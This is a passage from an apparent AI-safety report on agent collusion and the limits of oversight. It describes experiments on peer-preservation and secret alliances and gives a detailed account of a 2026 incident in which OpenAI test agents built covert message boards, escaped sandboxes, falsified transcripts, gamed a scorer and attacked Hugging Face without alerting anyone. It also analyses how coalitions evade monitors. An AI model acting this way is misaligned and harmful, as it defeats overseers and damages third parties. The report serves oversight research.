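Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that the team did not know why the models behaved this way. The models might be playing a role, repeating patterns from their training data, or applying their safety training against harm too broadly. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers also raised the possibility of "something resembling AI solidarity".

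A replication with five of the models gives some reason to doubt the last explanation. It confirmed that models did more to protect peers they had a good history with, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. One version replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. The four models in that test protected the human about as much as the AI. They seem to have been reluctant to harm either kind of colleague, rather than siding with AI against people.

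A company could still lose control of its agents if the ones grading others were too lenient to report failures. But leniency towards a familiar agent is different from joining strangers in an attack, and agents in separate sandboxes may have no history with one another. The experiments give a little evidence that history is not essential, since models also protected uncooperative peers, though less often. The agents' self-sacrifice in the July 2026 incident, described in the next section, is closer to what a coalition might need.

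### Whether agents accept an offer to collude

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested willingness more directly. It offered agents in four-player games a secret tool that would give them an unfair advantage over the other players. One tool was a private message channel, and the other gave secret advice on strategy. An agent that accepted had to choose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. Agents could refuse without a penalty.

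Ten of the 12 models accepted each tool at least 98% of the time, although the offer stated that it was secret and unfair to the others. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time. Yet both often accepted when the researchers described the same tools neutrally, still as private and exclusive but without calling them unfair:

| Model | Message channel, neutral offer | Secret advice, neutral offer |
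|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 49% |

The models accepted ordinary analysis and guidance tools with the same neutral description at most 37% of the time, so they weren't just accepting any tool. More recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the collusive tools when the description was neutral.

Acceptance fell sharply when the description of the offered tool raised ethical concerns, dropping to between 0% and 16% among the larger models. It also depended on the agents' stated goal. Without an instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the secret advice 14% of the time instead of 100%, but it still always accepted the message channel.

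An agent that wants to form an alliance also needs a willing partner. GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 97% of its proposed alliances based on secret advice, and Claude refused every invitation. Only 3% of GPT-4.1's attempts to use the secret-advice tool led to a working alliance. One model that refuses can therefore block many pairs, but it would do less to stop a coalition that needs only 40 out of 100 agents to join.

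Zeng and Rudzicz tested the tools on four small open models. One test used Liar's Bar, a card game in which players can bluff and the next player can challenge them. Agents with the message channel challenged 31% of other players' claims, compared with 98% before, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About 74% of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. An agent that checks another agent's work could similarly help that agent by choosing not to look closely.

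However, the agents in these games colluded against other players, not their overseers, and they had been instructed to try to win. The games show that many models will join a secret alliance when offered one, but not that they would look for one or risk retraining for it.

### Why agents might not join

Agents in a real organisation have different tasks. An agent that fixes billing faults makes no progress on them by helping another agent evade a check, and it may lose its chance to finish. If agents' aims come mainly from their instructions, agents with different jobs have different aims. A common aim would have to come from something they keep across tasks, such as a trait learned in training.

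Training can also give all the copies a shared reason to refuse to join. OpenAI reports that adding a little training on beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, improved a model's behaviour on dozens of evaluations in areas the training had not covered. The model also became harder to steer towards harm. Copies of such a model would share this resistance as well as their weaknesses. MacDiarmid and colleagues similarly found that varied safety training reduced the broader misbehaviour that followed from cheating.

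Progress on known tests does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, though. Anthropic reports substantial progress on its earlier blackmail tests, but also found new cases of concerning behaviour when researchers explored a wider range of simulated workplaces. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests. A model might behave better because it recognises a test, or it might act out the dramatic story it thinks the test is about.

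For the same reasons, misbehaviour in a test may not reveal a lasting goal. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research on earlier tests in which models schemed to preserve themselves. The scheming almost disappeared when the researchers removed language stressing the importance of the model's goal. Song's peer-preservation scenarios contained no such language, so this criticism does not explain their results. But in the replication, more reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peers more often and GPT-5.2 less often. In the collusion games, a few words could change a model's answer from never to always. A coalition that had to last through many tasks would need a more stable aim than these experiments have shown.

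Some agents might also report the others. Suppose a coalition has 40 members, each of which knows what the others are doing and has a 5% chance of telling the overseers. The chance that nobody reports the coalition is about 13% if the members decide independently, but 95% if they are copies that all decide alike. However, an agent can report only what it knows about, and in a coalition that never communicates, each member may know only about its own part.

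## The 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which isolated agents formed a coalition

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages during a security test, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Their coordination was therefore not purely silent, but nobody had given them a way to send the first message, and they had to find one before they could plan together.

Two detailed accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by three outside investigators who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They reconstructed events from a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and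 Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program and one known flaw in it. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag, and submit it as proof. The instructions forbid getting the flag any other way.

ExploitGym's developers did not intend to set impossible tasks, but they estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks.

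From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on this test, each in its own sandbox without internet access. They could all reach one shared service, a store of software packages for agents to install. Some had large enough budgets to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its products use to block dangerous cyber work.

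Most of the coalition's members were agents assigned impossible tasks. Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test (198 tasks) but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board.

### Two months of warning signs

On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in the package store asking for it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to write their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet using information from the notes. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access.

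On 26 June, agents in an earlier round of ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test and to an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Sustained heavy traffic from the agents caused the store to fail late on 4 July. Responders investigated on 5 July, found the administrator-level break-in, and took the store offline. They withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used, and on 6 July switched to a newly built store. The switch erased all the messages. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

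According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise that the message board existed or that the agents' communication mattered. Fortune, reporting on an August talk by OpenAI, wrote that the company discovered the messages in early July and removed the agents' ability to post them.

On either account, the clean-up erased the notes in the shared store but left the shared weights unchanged. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first board was running, so the model kept any habits it had learned from using the notes.

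### How the agents found one another

The first agents in the new round started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By 17:00 the next day, some were exchanging notes through the rebuilt store.

About five hours later, another agent, which later named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, opened a second board without knowing about the first. It had discovered that it could write to the store, spent hours testing whether this would help it cheat, and eventually concluded that its task was impossible. It had also noticed that many other agents were using the same store, so it left a short note asking for ideas. Other agents soon found the note and worked out how to reply. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

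Each agent acted alone until it read its first note. This early phase is the part of the incident that most resembles tacit coordination. Agents with the same kind of problem, the same training and few places to look separately turned to the same service. Most of them were looking for a way to cheat, not for partners, unlike Schelling's travellers in New York, who were trying to meet.

Besides the main board, Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, counts three other boards in the same store and at least two meeting places on the open internet. The agents also reinvented one another's conventions. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent found the main list of messages too long and created its own mailbox, apparently without having seen the first. Others later copied the second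 agent's version.

Agents often understood notes that seem too cryptic for an outsider. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared enough context because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

These inventions are weaker evidence of spontaneous coordination than they first appear, since the agents' choices matched partly because the research model had learned the same habit in training. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found rare cases in which agents had used improvised channels even though their official collaboration tool was switched off, and training had reinforced this. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data, rose sharply.

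The board could grow even if only a few agents had the habit. Its 1,200 members were a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched. As in the quiz game that Tan and colleagues built, a single note could reach every agent that later looked in the right place.

### What the agents did once they could talk

The agents began their large joint projects only after they had started exchanging messages. In less than a week, they posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. They mainly aimed to fool the automated scorer that would mark their work.

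Within an hour of the board's opening, one agent suggested that the agents could compute the flag for any task without attacking the target program, and another later confirmed that this worked. The agents could then have earned perfect scores by submitting the computed flags, but the research paper on ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the coalition's biggest projects, including much of the attack, were based on a mistaken belief.

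The agents called any agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its computed flag, because they expected the scorer to find the evidence in its transcript. They looked for ways to remove that evidence and make a false success look genuine. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, some to alter their transcripts, and others to tamper with the scoring.

About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent the newcomer its notes, and the newcomer became the main organiser. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

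The agents assigned owners and deadlines to projects, and posted words such as HOLD and VETO to stop others from changing shared files. In the experiments on silent coordination, copies of a model did badly when they had to take different roles, because nothing distinguished them. In this incident, each agent named itself and could say which part of the work it was taking.

### Self-sacrifice and confusion

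Some experiments could end the run of the agent that carried them out. For example, an agent could test how the scorer worked by leaving a small program running that would report back after the agent had submitted its answer and shut down. The agent gained nothing from this, and an error could make it fail its task. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One organiser approved a risky test only if the volunteer would accept "permadeath". Another volunteer tried to force its own system to restart and never came back, and the other agents warned against repeating the test.

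In many of these sacrifices, the agent thought it had little to lose. Poisoned agents believed they had probably failed already. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, then reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed the reporting programs set one up for itself but deleted it minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

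How little effort sharing took explains only part of the agents' generosity. Most of them freely shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues found very few explicit trades and no clear attempts to benefit from others' work without contributing. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to behave this way. A general habit of helping peers fits the evidence better, and OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate. The investigators add that agents may have interpreted requests on the board as instructions.

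The cooperation often broke down. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied. Agents overwrote one another's files despite requests to hold off. They also made confident but wrong predictions about when their systems would next restart. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. At least 19 agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, but at least one seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

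By the end of 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer. The investigators could not tell how much of the coordination had helped the agents and how much had distracted them.

The agents made more progress in falsifying records. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, showed actions that the agent had not taken. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests, although more skilful tampering would have been harder to detect. The agents almost always reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer rather than people, but the human investigators had to rely on the same transcripts. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding unless the investigators were reading different logs.

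### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 9 July, the board's founder noticed a restricted dataset there that recorded another model's attempts at similar tasks, and asked whether any agent had login credentials. The next morning, an agent found working credentials publicly exposed on the internet.

Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. After a second agent reproduced the method and posted it, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. The investigators found that among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, the share taking part rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. By that afternoon, agents could run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, they did so on 41 machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

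The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board had stopped at the same moment, and by early that day all 11 of the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. The investigators think an outside process probably ended these runs, but they do not know what it was. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted detection first revealed the attack.

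OpenAI did not yet know that the attackers were its own agents. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Meanwhile, other agents were still working inside OpenAI, and on 19 July some of them gained deep access to its research infrastructure. In a separate test run that day, agents based on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator control. This is coordination through traces, because the new agents benefited from a coalition they had never belonged to.

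A monitoring alert on 19 July led staff to stop the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July, they compared the stolen credentials with Hugging Face and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. Twelve days had passed since the first notes in the rebuilt store. On this report's three-level scale, the incident is best classed as a bounded loss of control, because the harm was serious but people could still stop it.

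### Why agents joined, and why none told anyone

The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
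| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

They did not have time to check these labels closely. For about 60% of the agents, the main reason was to learn about the scorer. Many had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help and just hoped to find something useful.

The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. Some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and continued anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". This suggests that seeing so many others take part made it easier to join, much as agents in the opinion experiments followed a visible majority.

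There were exceptions. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. A third vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the agent that had asked obeyed. The agents accepted this limit even though they were discussing it from a system they had broken into.

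Across all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none of them alerted anyone. Some reasoned that it was not their task. Others saw no easy way to contact anyone, but did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board, treating it as the proper authority.

This is bad news for overseers who hope that some member of a large coalition will alert them. If each of the 700 attackers had a 1% chance of alerting someone, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would stay silent was about 0.1%. Either the true rate was much lower, or the agents' choices were strongly correlated.

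### The wiki message boards

A second case came to light on 4 September, but the evidence is still preliminary. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd et al., 2026) describes agents that had been writing to the public wiki DSEwiki. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks, signed with 3,700 different names. The agents chose their own names, so the number of names is not a reliable count of how many agents took part. They identified themselves as OpenAI's agents. CPO Magazine's *Security Researchers Say OpenAI Agents Took Over a German Message Board* reports that OpenAI was still reviewing the case, and that the researchers believe OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site after the posts began.

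The agents had a series of difficult research questions to answer. They shared answers and discussed ways around their read-only access. A software developer later found similar messages on at least ten more sites, according to a news report carried by Euronext. Fortune reports that researchers think these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face, because they had permission to use the web and did not have to break out of a sandbox to reach it.

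How the agents came to use the same wiki matters for tacit coordination. The agents in the ExploitGym runs had one obvious shared service, whereas agents on the open web could choose from a vast number of sites. If many of them independently chose the same obscure wiki, their choices were very closely correlated. Alternatively, a few agents may have found the wiki first and the rest come across their posts, which would be coordination through traces.

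### Halfway to a takeover, or a test that went wrong

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. In a typical case from that time, a single agent edited a test so that its work would pass. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident found that more than 1,000 agents had worked together on projects that outlasted individual members, and had tried to cover their tracks.

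Cotra expanded the argument on 30 August in response to questions. Another jump of this size might lead agents to try to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company, and Cotra expects leading models to be capable of this within six months. The group could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could gradually take control of it and the models it developed next. If governments and armies also depended on those models, the agents might be able to seize power.

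One reader of the post doubted that most routes to a takeover, such as biological weapons or a sudden robot coup, would be available within six months. Another pointed out that, after the clarification, the six-month forecast seemed to cover only the first step, a hidden deployment. A third wondered whether "rogue agency" was the right description, since the system might just be trying very hard to complete its task and using communication and concealment to do so.

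OpenAI's interpretation is closer to the last one. In its technical report, it calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from peers that drew agents away from their goals. The models also lacked the safeguards that customers' agents have. In early experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and software from one of OpenAI's products cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's production AI reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the tested runs.

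The task-score reading explains the agents' motives well. They wanted to pass a test, seldom tried to deceive people, and had no evident plan to keep operating after the evaluation. This is only partly reassuring, because that limited aim was enough to unite hundreds of agents in a serious attack.

The conditions seem less unusual than OpenAI suggests. The agents began leaving notes in May, during training on tasks unrelated to hacking. If the wiki findings hold up, other agents did much the same while answering research questions. Several researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had shown a general tendency to improvise message boards since at least May.

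Cotra's "50%" is a judgment rather than a measurement, since nobody has a scale for the distance to a takeover. The path Cotra describes would also require agents to hide from people for months, and these agents hardly tried to hide. Cotra acknowledges this but thinks they could easily have hidden if they had focused on human investigators instead of a scorer. The incident does not test that claim. In the six days that the investigators studied most closely, the agents looked for a reliable way past a check that did not exist, and they did not find one.

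The investigation also left out much that would help decide between the two readings. It did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, or the company's response. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

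The investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had locked it away. They had too many records to read themselves, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

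## How oversight changes as the number of agents grows

The last condition for losing control is that overseers miss what the agents are doing, or see it and cannot stop it. Oversight gets harder as agents become more numerous or more capable, but the two problems have different remedies. If a company doubles the number of its agents, its staff have twice as much to check, and it can hire more staff or run more monitors. If it replaces the agents with more capable ones, the staff may have no more to check but may not understand what they see, in which case hiring more people with the same skills would help little.

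### What grows with the number of agents

The number of actions to review grows in proportion to the number of agents. Checking whether agents are working together takes more effort, because overseers have to compare agents with one another. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the comparisons. The 1,200 agents on the message board in the Hugging Face incident formed 719,400 pairs. A reviewer who spent one minute on each pair would need about six years of full-time work.

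A coalition can also have more than two members, so n agents can form about 2ⁿ different coalitions. That is roughly a million for 20 agents. For 1,200 agents, the number has more than 360 digits, so no computer could check every coalition.

Overseers do not have to compare every pair of agents to find a large coalition, because many of the pairs will consist of two members. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and pairs of attackers made up 34% of all pairs of agents on the message board. If a reviewer could recognise two attackers by comparing them, checking ten random pairs from the board would almost certainly reveal some. But overseers who did not know about the board would have had to sample from all the agents that OpenAI had launched. If there were 20,000 of those, only 0.12% of pairs would have consisted of two attackers, and a reviewer would have needed to compare about 570 pairs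 for an even chance of finding one.

More agents also produce more false alarms. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents that each take 100 actions a day, and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions. Even that low error rate produces about 1,000 false alerts across a million daily actions. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the company needs 21 people checking them full time.

Those people would rarely find a harmful action. If ten of the day's actions are harmful and the monitor flags nine of them, fewer than one alert in 100 is genuine. Reviewers who have dismissed 100 alerts in a row may well dismiss the next one. Staff may also investigate a genuine alert and still not act on it. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff traced a genuine alert to a message board and advised against stopping the run.

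If the monitor compared every pair of agents once a day with the same error rate, it would produce about 50,000 false alerts. To get back to 1,000, it could be wrong only once in 50,000 comparisons. The company could instead set the monitor to flag only strong evidence, but then it would miss more of the agents whose actions are only slightly suspicious.

### How many agents one person can supervise

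Robotics researchers have studied this question for more than twenty years. They call the number of robots one person can handle the fan-out. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an early way to estimate it, dividing the time a robot can work unattended by the time a person must then spend on it. If a robot works alone for eight minutes and then needs a minute of attention, one person can handle about eight.

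In early tests with simulated robots, the benefit of adding more robots leveled off at about eight. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites other research that puts the limit between eight and twelve. It also explains that operators can exceed this limit by directing many robots with one command, because their effort then grows more slowly than the number of robots. If each robot needs its own commands, effort grows in proportion to the number of robots.

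*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied field exercises run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one trained commander supervised a mixed swarm of more than 100 ground and air vehicles in a mock town. According to Oregon State University, the commander chose a "play" for the swarm and made small adjustments, as a quarterback does in American football, rather than driving the vehicles. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Adams as saying that the commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that the missions succeeded.

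The commander could direct 100 machines because they were all trying to carry out the play. Nobody asked the commander to check whether any were secretly following a different one. Rules for civilian flying are also much stricter, and *GURU* (2026) notes that in the United States one person needs a waiver to fly more than one small drone at a time.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 34 people monitored simulated drones without commanding them. They watched short videos of 4 to 24 drones and had to name the colour of the one that vanished partway through each video. Small changes in the number of drones between videos made little difference to accuracy. When the number jumped by eight or more, people did worse than when it had stayed the same, and some described feeling panicked. An operator of AI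 agents can start a thousand copies at once, a far larger jump than any in this experiment.

The driverless taxi company Waymo reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The assistants answer questions when a vehicle requests help, but they do not watch the vehicles continuously. This arrangement can grow with the fleet because the vehicles determine when they need a person. For the same reason, it would not expose an agent that had something to hide.

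The figures for coding agents are closer to those for early robots. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several agents at once. Eight usually ran three. Each developer's maximum was between three and eight, except for one who could hand small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud. The developers missed agents' questions, forgot what they had told each agent, and found the work tiring.

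Better tools help people manage more agents, but may not give people more control over them. Long and colleagues built a display that helped developers plan the work and see which agents needed attention. In a test with 16 developers, it raised the average peak number of agents from 2.31 to 3.25 and the number of tasks finished per minute by 63%. But the developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

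A person cannot read as fast as even one coding agent writes. According to figures that Long and colleagues collected, coding agents write 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while an adult reads about 5.3. Keeping up with a thousand agents writing continuously would therefore take more than 6,000 people reading continuously. People can also miss problems in the work they review. In an experiment Long and colleagues cite, with more than 100 developers, 94% missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor warned the developers, 56% accepted the malicious code.

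In these studies, the number of agents one person can oversee depends on the kind of oversight. One person can direct 100 cooperating machines, answer questions from about 40, or closely follow perhaps three. The software engineer Addy Osmani similarly writes in *Your parallel Agent limit* that people can supervise more agents than they can deeply understand. Finding a coalition is most like closely following agents, because the overseer has to understand why each one acts as it does.

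### Whether a larger coalition is easier to catch

Every agent that joins a coalition gives overseers another chance to catch a member. If a monitor catches each of 50 members independently with probability 0.05, the chance that it catches at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. With ten members, the chance is about 40%.

This advantage may disappear if the members divide the work so that each part looks harmless. Suppose a monitor has a 50% chance of catching a single agent that does the whole job. If 50 agents do the job together, the coalition is less likely to be detected than the single agent once the chance of catching each member falls below about 1.4%. If that chance is 0.2%, the whole coalition escapes detection more than 90% of the time. In experiments at the UK AI Security Institute, Makins, Angelini and colleagues found that monitors that watch agents one at a time become less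 likely to catch any attacker as more agents coordinate (*Multi-Agent AI Control*, 2026).

The 92% figure is also correct only if the monitor's errors are independent. If they are perfectly correlated, the monitor catches either every member of a coalition or none, so the chance of catching anyone stays at 5% however many agents join. A monitor may also fall between these extremes. Suppose it misses every case of nine out of ten equally common kinds of misconduct, but catches half the agents that commit the tenth kind. It still catches 5% of misbehaving agents on average, but if a coalition of 50 all misbehave in the same way, it catches at least one of them only about 10% of the time. A company that measured only the average could not tell this monitor from one that catches at least one member in 92% of such coalitions.

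Catching one member also doesn't reveal the whole coalition. In the 92% case, the monitor flags two or three of the 50 members on average. If the company also has 1,000 false alerts that day, its staff have to pick out the genuine alerts and then realise that those agents are connected.

### When agents are more capable than their overseers

More capable agents may defeat a check that would have caught weaker ones. Scalable oversight is the attempt to have weaker systems reliably supervise stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often it would succeed.

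They treated oversight as a contest between an attacker, which tries to get past oversight, and a guard, which tries to stop it. They scored the players with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rank players. If the guard's score is G and the attacker's is H, the guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

When the scores are equal, the guard wins half the time. A guard that is 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins 9%.

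Engels and colleagues compared each model's scores as a guard and as an attacker with its general ability, which they measured using Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until it was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line as its general ability increased, and level off when no further improvement was possible. Noughts and crosses has such a limit, because two perfect players always draw, however intelligent they are. The pattern held in a simple counting game they used as a test.

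They then measured the straight-line part in four games that resemble oversight:

| Game | What the guard has to do | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify the player who is secretly eliminating them | Both sides improve, guards faster |
| Debate | Judge which of two models is arguing for the right answer | Judges improve, debaters do not |
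| Backdoor Code | Find a harmful function hidden in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from an imaginary company | Guards improve, attackers do not |

In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers won more often because more of their hidden functions worked. They were no better at making a working function hard to find, so the pattern that looks worst for overseers is less alarming than it seems.

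#### Overseeing in steps

A weak overseer might do better by working up to a strong system in stages. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one, and so on. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

For example, suppose a guard is 800 points behind its target in general ability, but the game favours guards enough to make the two evenly matched. Suppose also that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. If the guard oversees the target directly, it wins 50% of the time. With one model in between, each guard has a 400-point advantage in the game and wins 91% of the time, so both steps succeed 83% of the time. With five steps, all five succeed 88% of the time. With more steps, the extra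 chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps, and overall success becomes less likely.

Extra steps do not help if the game favours attackers, because the guard is then at a disadvantage even against a model with the same general ability. Each step adds another contest the guard will probably lose.

Engels and colleagues used the slopes they had measured to find the best number of steps for each game. When the strongest system was 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, the best plan succeeded this often:

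| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the other figures, but it is close to no oversight, because a judge that guessed would be right half the time. The chances of successful oversight generally fell further as the gap in ability widened. Wargames had the lowest figure because the guards started too far behind the attackers, even though guards improved with ability and attackers did not.

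These percentages are calculations, since nobody carried out the later steps. They assume that success at one step does not affect the next, although an error that one overseer missed could make the next overseer worse. They also assume that the straight lines continue beyond the models tested, which date from early 2025 or before. The attackers had been told to play a role, and a model that can describe an escape in a game may not be able to carry one out. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the risk from a particular system today. But they show that a method can improve as models improve and still leave the overseer likely to lose.

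A coalition could make oversight less likely to succeed. Each game of Mafia has a single attacker, and Debate works only if the two debaters really oppose each other. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced models might instead work together to deceive the judge.

Repetition also raises the risk of failure. If a company has to repeat the whole process for each new generation of models, and each run has a 10% chance of failing permanently, it is more likely than not to have failed by the seventh run. Increasing the number of agents has a similar effect. An overseer with a 99% chance of winning each contest with an individual agent has a 63% chance of losing at least one of 100 independent contests.

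### Whether AI monitors share the errors of the models they check

The usual answer to the shortage of human reviewers is to use AI reviewers, which a company can copy as easily as it copies agents. Software developers already do this. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents, then studied Reddit discussions of such work. They found that one of the main ways developers coped was to hand part of the supervision to other agents.

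Using one model to monitor another works only if the monitor notices errors that the agent does not. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if their errors were random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

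When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself. It marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it could not recognise a right answer to a question it got wrong.

The bias extends beyond a model's own family. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the answers of many others, and every judge gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own. The bias remained after allowing for differences in accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time. On a version of the test with known answers, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model 41%.

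#### How much a second opinion adds

A company might try to avoid shared errors by using several monitors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it.

If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. The nine judges had a φ of 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) also arrived at about 2.6 votes for 21 combinations of models and prompts on a different task.

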